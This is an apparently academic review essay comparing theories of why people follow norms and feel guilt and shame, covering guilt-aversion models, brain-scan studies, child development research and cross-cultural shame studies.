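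Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, start from the fact that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Learning from surprises takes energy, and other people are a major source of surprises. Doing what others expect makes their reactions easier to predict. According to Theriault and colleagues, people learn to feel anxious at the prospect of violating others' expectations, and this anxiety is the feeling of obligation. It could explain why someone who needs the toilet waits until the end of a lecture, although nobody would punish her for leaving.

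Theriault and colleagues distinguish this anxiety from both a wish to be liked and personal values. For example, someone who tells a painful truth because she believes in honesty may have to overcome this anxiety to do so. They think the anxiety could develop from general abilities to learn and predict, without a module for norms.

Their theory is most convincing when other people are present. An anonymous participant at an imaginary traffic light won't face anyone's reaction, so the theory can explain her waiting only if anxiety learned in company persists when she is alone. In their commentary *The epistemic value of conformity*, Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021) call the motive intrinsically fragile. People can make their lives more predictable in other ways, such as avoiding company.

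The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains compliance by conditional preferences, meaning that a person prefers to follow a social norm only if she believes that enough others follow it and that enough others think she ought to. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso contrast this with a stable preference for a principle such as fairness. Someone who simply likes fairness would share money equally anywhere, while someone with a conditional preference might share equally at home but keep the larger part in a place where everybody else did so and nobody minded.

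About 30% of participants answered the traffic light scenarios in roughly this way. The fifth who always followed the rule didn't, but they don't refute Bicchieri's account, because by her definition they are following something more like a personal or moral rule than a social norm. Her account also conflicts less with the other three than it seems to, because it specifies when people will comply but not where the preference for complying comes from. A person could learn to find compliance rewarding only when others comply too.

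### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose researchers taught people an arbitrary rule for doing a task over several weeks. Half the participants would receive warm approval each time they followed the rule, and the other half would only hear it stated and see others follow it. Everyone would then do the task alone for several more weeks.

If compliance is a learned reward, the first group should comply more at the start, then less once the approval stops, since a learned reward usually loses its appeal when nothing reinforces it. If there is a primitive norm motive, the two groups should comply at similar rates, provided both have acquired the norm, and compliance should not decline much in either. Sripada and Stich's observation that people reliably follow the norms of their upbringing throughout life favours the second prediction. But most people keep receiving approval all their lives,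 so the observation is also consistent with a learned reward.

The researchers could next tell the participants, truthfully, that everyone else had abandoned the rule and no longer cared about it. People with conditional preferences should stop following it almost at once. Those who comply out of habit or because they have learned to enjoy it should continue for a while. Advocates of a primitive motive would need to specify how a rule leaves the norm system before they could make a clear prediction.

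To test whether people comply to avoid being unpredictable, researchers would have to separate what others predict from what others demand. They could tell participants that the rest of the group expects them to follow the rule but thinks they are free to break it. The anxiety that Theriault and colleagues describe should still push participants to comply, although Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm would not be met. Researchers could also tell participants in advance exactly how the others would react to a violation. This should relieve anxiety about unpredictable reactions but make little difference to someone who thinks she ought to comply.

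The existing evidence gives Bicchieri some support. In the experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues, it mattered whether participants thought others' expectations were legitimate, even though violating an illegitimate expectation is just as unpredictable as violating a legitimate one. But people may also dislike disappointing a partner. In *I Know I Should*, Leibo, Levine and colleagues describe experiments suggesting that doing something together creates a sense of commitment, which makes people persist even when their interests diverge. Researchers would therefore need to check whether participants were upset about letting someone down, a feeling closely related to guilt, or merely uneasy about what might happen next.

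## Guilt: what triggers it and what it makes people do

People may follow a norm when nobody is watching because they expect to feel guilty if they break it. Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's bicycle, forgets to lock it outside a shop and comes out to find it gone. He realises that she has lost her bicycle because of him. He feels guilty, tells her and offers to buy her a new one.

Each step can happen without the next. If a thief had cut through a good lock, the man would know about the loss but might not blame himself. Someone with psychopathic traits might know he was to blame and feel nothing, and someone who feels dreadful may still keep quiet. Some of the steps also need abilities that aren't specific to guilt, such as working out who or what is to blame, which people also do for floods and lost football matches.

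### From the act to the amends

Yu, Koban and colleagues (2019), in *A generalizable multivariate brain pattern for interpersonal guilt*, summarise the judgements that emotion theorists think produce guilt: a person recognises that something she did or failed to do is making someone suffer, cares about or identifies with the sufferer, and blames herself because she could have acted differently. Vaish (2018), in *The prosocial functions of early social emotions*, reduces this to sympathy for a victim and awareness of having caused the harm. Neither is enough alone, since a bystander can feel sorry for a victim without feeling guilty, and a child can clean up her own mess without caring whom it upset.

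One way to calculate a person's share of responsibility is to divide the harm by the number of people who caused it, so that 12 units of harm caused by three people count as four for each. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* reports that the anterior middle cingulate cortex, an area near the midline of the brain, responded more strongly to this number in people who were generally inclined to repair harm they had done. This response partly accounted for the link between that inclination and how much they compensated victims.

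Guilt is hard to observe. Nikolić and Hepach (2026) conclude in *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* that it has no clear typical facial expression, though some researchers have linked it to lowered eyebrows and touching the neck. Researchers therefore usually ask people how guilty they feel, or infer guilt from attempts to make amends. The second method can mislead, because people also apologise to avoid trouble.

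In an early experiment that Vaish describes, students who thought they had done someone great harm were more likely to help that person than students who thought they had done only minor harm. Guilty people sometimes also help people they haven't harmed. In an experiment discussed in *A Theory of Guilt Appeals*, Regan, Williams and Sparling led people to believe they had damaged a stranger's camera, which made them more willing to help somebody else. Vaish suggests that guilt makes people worry about their standing with the whole group. They may also help because they want to feel better about themselves.

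Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior* that when more than two people are involved, a guilty person may help the victim at someone else's expense.

Guilty people also sometimes punish themselves, especially if they can't make amends. Nelissen and Zeelenberg named this the "Dobby effect", after the house-elf in the Harry Potter books who hurts himself whenever he disobeys. Self-punishment can be hard to distinguish from repair. In one experiment that Yu and colleagues analysed, participants could take some of the electric shocks meant for a partner they had let down, which helped the partner but also hurt themselves.

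### Four possible triggers

Researchers disagree about what triggers guilt. Breaking a norm and harming someone are two candidates. In an often-cited 1994 article, Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton treated guilt as something that happens mainly between people who matter to each other and that helps to protect their relationship. Economists have focused on disappointing other people's expectations. The man with the bicycle broke a norm, harmed someone, threatened a relationship and disappointed expectations, so his case can't show which of these triggers guilt. Other cases separate them better.

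| Case | Breaks a norm? | Harms someone? | Endangers a relationship? | Disappoints someone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believer secretly eats a forbidden food | Yes | No | No | Not unless someone finds out |
| A careful driver hits a stranger who runs into the road | No | Yes | No | No |
| A son moves abroad although his mother hoped he would stay | Perhaps not | She is sad | Perhaps | Yes |
| A passenger survives a crash that kills the others | No | Not by anything she did | No | No |

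People in all four situations may say they feel guilty, but they may not mean the same thing. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that the driver feels "agent-regret", a kind of regret people can feel about their own actions even when they were not at fault.

*Do not play God* distinguishes "deontological" guilt, about breaking a moral rule, from "altruistic" guilt, about another person's suffering. It describes experiments that induced each kind separately, using facial expressions and the inner dialogue typical of it. According to *Mean diffusivity related to rule-breaking guilt*, guilt about breaking rules is more focused on oneself, and punishment helps to put things right with authority. That would make sense for the believer, who has nobody to compensate but could do penance. The experiments are less convincing than they sound, though, because the two groups of participants rehearsed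 different thoughts, which might have made their reactions differ even if there were only one kind of guilt.

There is better evidence that guilt doesn't require an existing relationship. In the experiment with electric shocks, participants had anonymous partners who changed from trial to trial, yet participants felt guiltiest when they alone had caused a partner's pain. A relationship may still make guilt stronger.

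Guilt may not require a broken norm. In an experiment in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, participants chose between a safe sum of money and a lottery, sometimes for both themselves and a partner. When the partner did badly in the lottery, participants were less happy if they had chosen the lottery themselves than if the partner had chosen it. Choosing a fair lottery breaks no obvious norm. But participants rated their happiness rather than their guilt, so they may only have regretted the choice.

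Survivor guilt is hard for all four proposals to explain. Yu and colleagues note that survivors may wrongly hold themselves responsible for what happened to the others. If so, survivor guilt has an ordinary trigger but rests on a mistaken belief. People may instead feel guilty about being better off than others who deserved no less. The difference matters because if a survivor fully accepted that there was nothing she could have done and still felt guilty, guilt would look encapsulated, like the Müller-Lyer illusion. But it is hard to be sure that she has fully accepted this.

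People can also feel guilty about what their group has done. *Guilty by association* reports three experiments with 90 people, who either harmed victims themselves or watched members of their own group do so. The researchers had created the groups for the experiments. The more responsibility participants felt they shared with the wrongdoers, the more they showed signs of guilt.

### Guilt as a cost

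Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) turned the idea of disappointed expectations into a formula. In an economic model, a person chooses whatever gives her the highest utility, a number that stands for how much she prefers an outcome. Their model, in the form that Chang, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion*, use for a trust game, is:

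U = M − θ × max(0, E − x)

M is the money she keeps, x is what she gives the other player and E is what she believes that player expects. The term max(0, E − x) is the shortfall, which can't go below zero, so she gets no bonus for giving more than the other player expects. Her sensitivity to guilt, θ (theta), determines how much each unit of shortfall bothers her.

In a trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Suppose a trustee holds 40 and believes the investor expects 20 back. If she returns x, her utility is 40 − x − θ × max(0, 20 − x), where θ is her sensitivity to guilt.

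| Amount returned | Utility if θ = 0.5 | Utility if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| 10 | 30 − 5 = 25 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |

For each unit of the expected 20 that she keeps, she gains 1 and loses θ to guilt. She does best by returning exactly 20 if θ is above 1, and nothing if θ is below 1. If θ is exactly 1, any amount from 0 to 20 is equally good for her.

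The same trustee would return 30 if she thought the investor expected 30, and nothing if she thought he expected nothing. This distinguishes guilt aversion from a simple preference for equal shares. But the formula doesn't distinguish reasonable expectations from greedy ones, so a trustee with a high θ would be easy to exploit. In the experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues, people cared whether others were entitled to their expectations, so a realistic model probably needs to account for what people owe one another.

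Chang and colleagues tested the model with 30 people recruited on an American university campus. All of them first played as investors, deciding how much of $10 to invest on each round and saying how much they expected back. The researchers multiplied every investment by four. Later, 17 of them played 28 rounds as trustees in a brain scanner, responding to the real investments. On each round they said how much they thought the investor expected, then anonymously chose how much to return.

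On average, the trustees thought investors expected to get back 44% of the multiplied sum, and the trustees returned 38%. When they thought an investor expected more, they returned more. Afterwards they said they would have felt guiltier if they had returned less. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* reports similar averages, 44% and 36%.

The formula doesn't fit perfectly. It predicts that a trustee will return either everything she thinks the investor expects or nothing, yet some trustees returned 10% or 20% less than they thought the investor expected. Perhaps guilt grows faster than the shortfall, so that small shortfalls hardly bother people.

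A bigger worry is that beliefs about what others expect may not cause generosity. Someone who already plans to return half may assume that everyone expects half. Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem by telling players what their partners really expected, and found almost no relationship between those expectations and what players gave. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the theory, at least for the games they used.

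Other researchers have since studied guilt aversion by telling trustees the investor's actual belief. In an example from *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences*, a trustee gets 910 yen for betraying the investor and 650 for cooperating. The investor gets 220 yen if she betrays him and 780 if she cooperates. An investor who is 80% sure of cooperation expects 0.8 × 780 + 0.2 × 220 = 668 yen, so betrayal leaves him 448 short of what he expected. The trustee gains 260 by betraying him, so she should cooperate if her guilt sensitivity, θ, is above 260/448, or about 0.58. If the investor is only 20% sure, the shortfall is 112 and θ must be above about 2.3. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a trustee who cooperates only with the confident investor is responding to his expectation. However, she may want to reward his trust rather than avoid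 guilt.

### What brain scans add

In the study by Chang and colleagues, trustees who returned what they thought the investor expected had more activity in several brain regions, including the insula. When they returned less, they had more activity in areas linked to reward, such as the nucleus accumbens. The insula result persisted after the researchers controlled for how much money the trustees had given up, and it was stronger in trustees who said they would have felt especially guilty about returning less.

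The results fit a person weighing money against an unpleasant feeling she expects, but they aren't evidence of a mechanism specialised for guilt. The same network responds to pain, disgust, unfair offers and unexpected events, and Chang and colleagues suggest that it may be domain-general. They also acknowledge that they can't separate guilt from empathy with a disappointed investor. The claims about differences between people are based on only 17 trustees.

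Research on the insula is also inconsistent. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* links the left insula to responsibility for a partner's bad luck. *Do not play God* cites a study in which the insula responded selectively to guilt about broken rules. If the insula responds to both, its activity is weak evidence of which kind of guilt a person has.

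Yu and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern of brain activity across many areas. They used data from two experiments in which participants estimated numbers of dots and a mistake could cause a partner pain. In the first, with 24 people in China, the partner received shocks if either player made a mistake. The researchers trained a computer program to distinguish trials on which only the participant was wrong from trials on which both players were. They then tested it on 19 people in Switzerland, whose partners were their friends, and on people who were in pain, saw unpleasant images or remembered emotional events.

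| What the program had to tell apart | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| China: only the participant caused the partner's pain, or both players did | 88% |
| China: only the participant caused the partner's pain, or only the partner did | 71% |
| Switzerland: the participant's mistake caused the friend's pain, or the friend's own mistake did | 74% |
| Switzerland: the participant's mistake caused the friend pain, or only harmless warmth | 74% |
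| High or medium physical pain | 57% |
| Remembered guilt or remembered sadness | 33% |
| Remembered guilt or remembered shame | 60% |

The pattern also predicted how much of the partner's pain people in the Chinese experiment agreed to take on. This is better evidence of specialisation than activity in the insula alone, because the program didn't simply respond to anything unpleasant. But the two Swiss comparisons in the table, which best isolate responsibility and harm, fell just short of statistical significance.

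It is also unclear whether the program detects guilt. It couldn't recognise remembered guilt, and people whose brains showed the pattern more strongly didn't report feeling guiltier. Yu and colleagues suggest that the ratings, taken after the scan, came too late or that the samples were too small. A simpler reading is that the pattern reflects discovering that one has just hurt somebody, an early step in guilt. None of the tests involved breaking a rule without hurting anyone, so they provide little evidence about guilt over breaking norms. Even a perfectly reliable pattern could come from learning, as the brain's response to written words does.

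### Guilt in young children

In the 1990s, researchers gave children aged two to four a toy that was rigged to break and told them it was precious. Some of the children tried to mend it or admitted what had happened, and later studies found similar behaviour at 18 months. But a toddler might try to mend a toy out of sympathy for its owner or a preference for unbroken toys, rather than guilt.

Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2016), in *The early emergence of guilt-motivated prosocial behavior*, separated these explanations. They tested 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. As The Atlantic describes it, a marble knocked over part of an experimenter's block tower, and she said "Oh no" in a mildly sad voice. Either the child or another adult seemed to have caused the accident. In other conditions, the same kind of mishap harmed nobody. Three-year-olds did most to repair the damage when they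 had caused it and it had upset someone. Two-year-olds did more to repair the damage whenever someone was harmed, whoever was to blame, which suggests sympathy rather than guilt.

The experiment shows that three-year-olds combine information about harm with information about who caused it. It doesn't show that they have a separate guilt mechanism, because sympathy and a wish to undo mistakes could together produce the same result. It also doesn't separate harm from breaking a norm, because the experimenter had asked the children not to damage the tower. A child who thought she had knocked it over might also have felt that she had disobeyed.

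Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*, tested whether children care who repairs a harm. The 128 two- and three-year-olds played a game with a toy train that carried coloured water. The train then had an accident that affected an adult player, and either the child or another adult seemed responsible. The researchers measured the children's pupils, which stay wide while a person is aroused. When someone else had caused the accident, the children calmed down no matter who repaired the harm. When they had caused it themselves, they calmed down if they repaired the harm but stayed aroused if another adult did. The effect was weaker in two-year-olds.

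The children may have wanted to do the repair themselves to restore the relationship, or to show that they weren't naughty, and their wide pupils don't show which. Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, describes an experiment in which chimpanzees were more satisfied when they helped another chimpanzee themselves than when a third party did it. He thinks they partly wanted the credit. The same could be true of children who have just caused an accident. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* takes children's guilt as evidence that they have sincerely adopted their group's view of them, and aren't just managing their reputations. It would be better to test this with a version of the experiment in which nobody could find out who made the repair.

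The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues staged mishaps for the same children at 22, 33 and 45 months. Those who showed more signs of guilt tended to break fewer rules at 56 months, which makes it plausible that guilt helps children to internalise norms. But a cautious child may both look upset after an accident and obey rules later, without the first causing the second, and fearful children did show more guilt. Children whose mothers relied heavily on commands and threats showed less. Self-control probably matters too. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* cites studies by Kochanska's group in which children who were better at holding back their impulses had internalised more rules. In one of those studies, mothers rated both qualities, so some may have given high ratings on both because they thought well of their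 children in general.

Children start making amends before they fully understand guilt in others. In *Young children's responses to guilt displays* (2011), Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello found that four-year-olds seem to know that an explicit apology helps, but that children don't grasp the remorse behind it until about five.

### An evolved programme or a learned category

On one view, guilt is an evolved programme triggered when a person realises that she has hurt somebody she depends on. It draws her attention to the harm, makes her uncomfortable and motivates her to make amends. Tomasello thinks humans evolved guilt along with joint commitments, in which partners agree to do something together. Young children keep working until their partner has been rewarded too, and often apologise if they break a commitment. Chimpanzees stop once they have their own reward and do nothing special to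 placate their partner.

The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that humans have inherited something relevant, but it doesn't show that what they inherited is guilt. A three-year-old has grown up with adults who tell her to say sorry and point out what she has done, while chimpanzees get no such training. An inherited interest in other people's approval, combined with this upbringing, could also explain the difference.

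The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that each emotion has its own programme. In her theory, the brain uses concepts learned from experience to make sense of sensations in the body and events in the world. The man whose neighbour has lost her bicycle experiences the sinking feeling in his stomach as guilt because he has learned the concept of guilt. Someone with different concepts might experience it as dread of the neighbour's anger. Two people's guilt need not have any bodily feeling or brain pattern in common. Heyes similarly thinks people learn to turn vaguely bad feelings into guilt.

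Barrett's theory easily explains why guilt has no standard facial expression and why the brain pattern for causing harm didn't appear when people remembered feeling guilty. It less easily explains why a program trained on brain scans of Chinese participants worked fairly well on scans of Swiss ones. Barrett could reply that the program detects what instances of guilt have in common on average, and that Chinese and Swiss adults have learned similar concepts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the Chinese *nei jiu*, the German *schuldig* and the French *coupable* all refer to kinds of guilt.

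Differences in vocabulary between languages are weak evidence on either side. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* notes that the German word *Schuld* means both "guilt" and "debt", but this doesn't show that Germans feel guilt differently from English speakers.

Behaviour allows a more direct comparison between cultures, but few researchers have made one. *Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom* used the same trust game in both countries. Nikolić and Hepach describe a study in which Chinese children aged five and six apologised and helped to repair harm that members of their group had done. They also point out that most research on guilt in young children comes from Western countries. Guilt-like behaviour isn't confined to the West, but all these participants live in large societies with schools and much explicit moral teaching.

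Three-year-olds' attempts at repair are the hardest evidence to explain on the learned-category view, because children make them before they understand guilt in other people well. Supporters of that view can say that these children feel sympathy and discomfort but not yet guilt. The dispute is then partly about the word "guilt", since both sides could agree that young children have a motive to repair harm they have caused, and that older children learn to call it guilt and to feel it about other things.

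Researchers could help test whether the motive to repair one's own harm is inherited or learned by repeating the block tower experiment in communities where adults seldom ask small children to apologise or discuss who caused an accident. An inherited motive should appear at about three there too, while one that children learn from such conversations should appear later or be weaker.

They would also need a version in which a child breaks a rule but harms nobody, such as playing a solitary game and then discovering that she had played it wrongly. A child who was upset only when someone had been hurt might have an inherited guilt programme for dealing with harm, but she would still have to learn to feel guilty about breaking norms.

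## Shame: a response to wrongdoing or to losing others' regard

The woman who emptied the office coffee pot might feel ashamed as well as guilty. She may be ashamed because she thinks only a selfish person would walk off like that, or because her colleague saw her and the office may now think less of her. Usually both explanations fit. To separate them, we can ask whether she would feel ashamed if nobody had seen her, or if somebody else had taken the last cup and everyone blamed her.

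If shame is a judgement that one has fallen short of a standard, it belongs with the mechanisms that make people follow norms. If it is a response to losing other people's regard, it could exist without norms, since people also lose regard for being weak, ill or ugly.

### Shame as a judgement of oneself

The psychologist June Tangney has done much of the research behind the first view. In *Proneness to Shame and Proneness to Guilt*, Tangney, Youman and Stuewig build on a distinction that Helen Block Lewis drew in 1971. Both emotions follow a failure or a misdeed, but a person condemns her act when she feels guilty and herself when she feels ashamed. After hurting a friend's feelings with a remark, someone prone to guilt keeps thinking about what she said, while someone prone to shame concludes that she is a bad friend and feels small and worthless.

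Tangney's group asked several hundred children and adults to describe times when they had felt shame and guilt. Other people were usually present in both cases, and solitary shame was no less common than solitary guilt. This is good evidence that shame doesn't require an audience, although people often think of shame as public and guilt as private. A person alone can still worry about being found out, however. Tangney and colleagues accept that ashamed people feel more exposed and more aware of others' disapproval than guilty people do. They think this is because someone who considers herself a horrible person easily assumes that others have noticed.

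Shame is hard to measure because people confuse the words "shame" and "guilt". On questionnaires that ask how often people feel each emotion, scores for the two typically correlate at above 0.7. Tangney's questionnaire avoids both words. In one item, people imagine that a co-worker gets the blame for their mistake. Keeping quiet and avoiding the co-worker counts as shame, while feeling unhappy and eager to put things right counts as guilt. But someone who would keep quiet for fear of losing her job also scores points for shame. If a study using this questionnaire finds that shame leads to hiding and guilt to repair, the result comes partly from how the questionnaire defines the two emotions.

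Even if shame is a judgement of oneself, the standards behind it need not be social norms. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, connect shame with feeling inadequate compared with one's ideal self, and guilt with feeling responsible for harm. A pianist who plays badly when alone may be ashamed, though she has broken no rule of her group.

### Shame as a forecast of lost regard

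The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his colleagues think shame evolved to protect people from losing others' regard. They call this the information threat theory, because the threat comes from other people learning something discreditable. In a UC Santa Barbara news report, Sznycer says shame stops people from damaging their relationships, much as pain stops them from damaging their bodies.

The theory starts from how much people in small societies depend on one another. Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018), in *The true trigger of shame*, cite a study of the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. At some point in their lives, 65% of participants had been so ill or injured that they needed family and friends to provide for them. Someone in that condition whom nobody valued might have died.

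On this theory, shame discourages a person from acts that would lose her more regard than the acts are worth. If she does one anyway, shame makes her conceal it. If others find out, it makes her appease them, become more helpful or sometimes turn aggressive.

Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023), in *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, give the example of someone deciding whether to eat the last slices of pizza and leave none for a co-worker. Suppose the pizza is worth 3 to her, and the co-worker's regard, which she would lose if found out, is worth 10. If there is a 20% chance that the co-worker will find out, her expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she should eat the pizza. If the chance is 50%, her expected loss is 5, so she should leave it. The shame she feels at the thought of eating it should be proportional to this expected loss. If it were too weak, she would lose her reputation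 for some pizza, and if it were too strong, she would miss opportunities that nobody would have minded her taking.

Guilt should work differently from shame, because the harm remains even if nobody finds out. Sznycer and colleagues suggest that someone who feels shame but no guilt about infidelity might have an affair and hide it.

### Matching shame to disapproval

If the theory is right, people should expect to feel most ashamed of whatever would make others think worst of them. *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues, 2016) tested this with up to 29 short descriptions of acts, traits and circumstances, such as being a bad parent, having poor table manners or not knowing how to fire a gun. One group rated how much shame they would feel if each description were true of them. Another group rated how negatively they would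 view someone of their own sex and age if it were true of that person. The researchers averaged each group's ratings for each description, then correlated the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

The raters never communicated, and no one gave both kinds of rating, so people can't have produced the match by trying to be consistent.

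In *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 15 small-scale communities, including Shuar foragers and gardeners in Ecuador, herders in Tuva and Amazigh farmers in Morocco. The 12 descriptions included "You steal from members of your community" and "You are ugly".

| Where | Participants | Correlation of shame with local disapproval | Correlation of shame with disapproval elsewhere |
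|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 118 | 0.69 | 0.63 (India), 0.74 (Israel) |
| India | 155 | 0.79 | 0.63 (United States), 0.72 (Israel) |
| Israel | 165 | 0.67 | 0.59 (United States), 0.55 (India) |
| 15 small-scale communities | 899 | 0.84 on average, from 0.69 to 0.94 | 0.69 on average, from 0.21 to 0.95 |

Shame in one country should match disapproval in another only where people in both disapprove of the same things. A follow-up in the 2016 study used descriptions chosen because Americans and Indians would probably disagree about some of them. When their disapproval didn't match, shame in one country no longer tracked disapproval in the other.

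The researchers also checked whether any unpleasant emotion would show the same pattern. They asked new groups in the United States and India to rate shame, sadness, anxiety or disapproval.

| Emotion | Correlation with disapproval, United States | Correlation with disapproval, India |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Sadness | 0.23 | 0.36 |

These results seem solid. In *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020) replicated the shame study with students in Hawaii, using criteria for success that they had set in advance.

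But the correlations are between averages over dozens of people, which remove most individual quirks. They show that the things most people would be ashamed of are the things most people look down on, but not how accurately any one person's shame predicts what her own neighbours would think.

### Shame in people who have done nothing wrong

Robertson and colleagues begin with a US Navy sailor who confessed to a rape and murder and later apologised in shame to the victim's family. He had been on duty aboard his ship at the time of the crime, and the DNA matched another man, who said he had acted alone. The case is weaker evidence for the information threat theory than it looks, because the sailor came to feel responsible after aggressive questioning and so may have been ashamed of something he thought he had done.

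Their first experiment avoids this problem. They asked 277 American adults to imagine being a waiter who shares a box of tips with four colleagues. The waiter puts a $50 note of his own into the box and takes out $50 in change. In one version, nobody else is there. In another, two colleagues walk in as he takes the money, but they are looking for a lost phone and may not have noticed. In a third, they stare straight at him. Participants expected to feel more ashamed when the distracted colleagues were there than when nobody was. Expected shame was higher still when the colleagues stared, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Participants also expected to want to avoid eye contact and leave.

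In every version, the waiter knows he is innocent, so a theory in which shame requires judging that one has done wrong can't easily explain the difference. The difference may be easier to explain if people use "shame" loosely to mean embarrassment at looking like a thief.

In the second experiment, 57 female students met in groups, earned tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each student then read on a computer that all the others had given everything. Next she read either that everyone wanted to keep working with her or that nobody did, with comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help." The researchers had assigned acceptance or rejection at random. Rejected students felt more ashamed, and the amount a student had given had no detectable effect on her shame.

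Even among the 25 students who had given everything, the 13 who were then rejected reported more shame than the 12 who weren't. The difference was about as large as in the whole sample, but with so few people it was only marginally significant (p = 0.055, one-sided).

Robertson and colleagues conclude that losing others' regard is enough to cause shame and that wrongdoing is unnecessary. The second claim is better supported, because a student who had given everything knew that the complaint about her was false. But she had also chatted with the others at the start, and when all of them rejected her, she may have concluded that there was something unlikeable about her. That would be a judgement of her whole self, which Tangney's theory requires. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to measure what the students thought of themselves before they reported any shame.

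The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. In *The Self-Conscious Emotions* (2007), a handbook that Tangney edited with Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins, one chapter describes social disapproval as a strong trigger of shame. The two sides still disagree about whether disapproval causes shame directly or only by changing how people see themselves.

### Does a close match require a dedicated mechanism?

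Sznycer and his colleagues argue that such a close match across such different places must come from a system that natural selection designed, but there are several simpler explanations.

All the correlations come from imagined situations. Defenders consider this a strength, because people have to decide what to do before anyone reacts, so the theory is about anticipated shame. But a person who reads "You steal from members of your community" and rates her shame may just be rating how bad stealing is. The other group would then be answering almost the same question. This could also explain why sadness didn't match disapproval, since people expect to be sad about many misfortunes that nobody would hold against them.

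Leroux and colleagues put each of 25 actions into three settings, such as yelling at a rock concert, on the metro and in a library. Even in the most suitable settings, where there was little to be ashamed of, shame and disapproval correlated at 0.57 in the United States and 0.46 in India. Among the most disgraceful versions, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.77. Leroux and colleagues call this high precision, but they admit that the groups rating shame and disapproval may both have simply been rating how wrong each action was, and that people may be ashamed of what they themselves disapprove of, rather than what others do.

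Shared cultural knowledge would be enough to produce a close match. Suppose one group of motorists rated how nervous they would be about committing various offences near a police car, and another rated how severely the courts should punish each offence. The average ratings would probably match well because both groups know that drunk driving is worse than bad parking, so the match would not show that humans evolved a system for tracking traffic penalties.

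General-purpose learning could also turn this knowledge into a feeling. In the equation for learning from smiles and frowns, a person's expectation gradually approaches the average reaction she gets. If people react to stealing with −5 and to poor table manners with −1, the prospect of stealing will come to feel about five times as bad. She can learn this without stealing, by watching what happens to thieves and listening to gossip. A good learner's shame should therefore closely match others' disapproval, whether or not the learning mechanism is specialised.

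Among the 15 communities, those that were closer together, or had more similar languages or religions, didn't agree with each other more. This makes it less likely that the agreement comes from neighbouring or related societies copying each other's values. But communities can reach the same values independently, because a thief or a lazy worker is a burden to the neighbours whether they herd animals or catch fish. The study also used general descriptions, such as "He is lazy" rather than "He fishes only once a week". "Lazy" is already a criticism in any language that has a word for it, so some of the agreement between cultures comes from the wording.

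The same method has produced similar results for pride. In *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies* (2018), pride correlated with local approval at 0.66 on average. Sznycer and his colleagues regard pride as a second evolved system, the counterpart of shame. A sceptic could say that pride and shame both simply draw on people's knowledge of what their neighbours consider good and bad.

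### The defenders' reply

Leroux and colleagues answer their own objection with evidence that doesn't depend on correlations. Victims of rape and torture often feel ashamed although they know they did nothing wrong. People feel more ashamed of an act when others know about it, though what they know about themselves hasn't changed. And people who accidentally harm someone feel more shame if the victim is a likeable employee than a tyrannical boss.

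The effect of publicity is the most persuasive of these, and it fits the tip box experiment. The comparison between the employee and the boss is less helpful, because people may themselves think it worse to hurt someone nice. Victims may also blame themselves, however unfairly. Together, though, the evidence makes it hard to maintain that other people's opinions matter only after a person has condemned herself.

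Studying people whose own values differ from their group's would be more decisive. For example, a woman might think hunting is wrong but live among people who admire good hunters. She should be ashamed of killing a deer if shame follows her own standards, but more ashamed of missing one if it follows other people's regard.

Even if shame follows other people's regard, its mechanism might be learned. Landers and Sznycer (2022), in *The evolution of shame and its display*, argue that it is inherited because shame occurs in every known culture and its components appear early. They also doubt that instruction and reinforcement explain its development, because learned social fears are hard to extinguish. This last argument is weak, since a fear that is hard to lose may still have been learned.

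The way ashamed people behave is better evidence for dedicated machinery. They slump, lower their heads, look away and say little. Adults who have been blind from birth do this too, and they can't have learned it by watching others. Many other animals, from macaques to stone crabs, show submission in similar ways. This suggests that humans inherited a bodily response to defeat or low status. But working out how a particular community would view dozens of different acts is a separate task. People could learn to do that and then respond with the inherited posture.

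Landers and Sznycer also reply to the objection that shame varies between cultures, by proposing that the system has a fixed structure with settings that depend on circumstances. For example, losing someone's regard should matter more where it is hard to make new friends. Sznycer and his colleagues found that East Asian participants were more prone to shame than Western ones, partly because they thought new relationships were harder to form. The theory predicted this result, but ordinary reasoning about what they could lose would also make people more careful with friends they can't replace.

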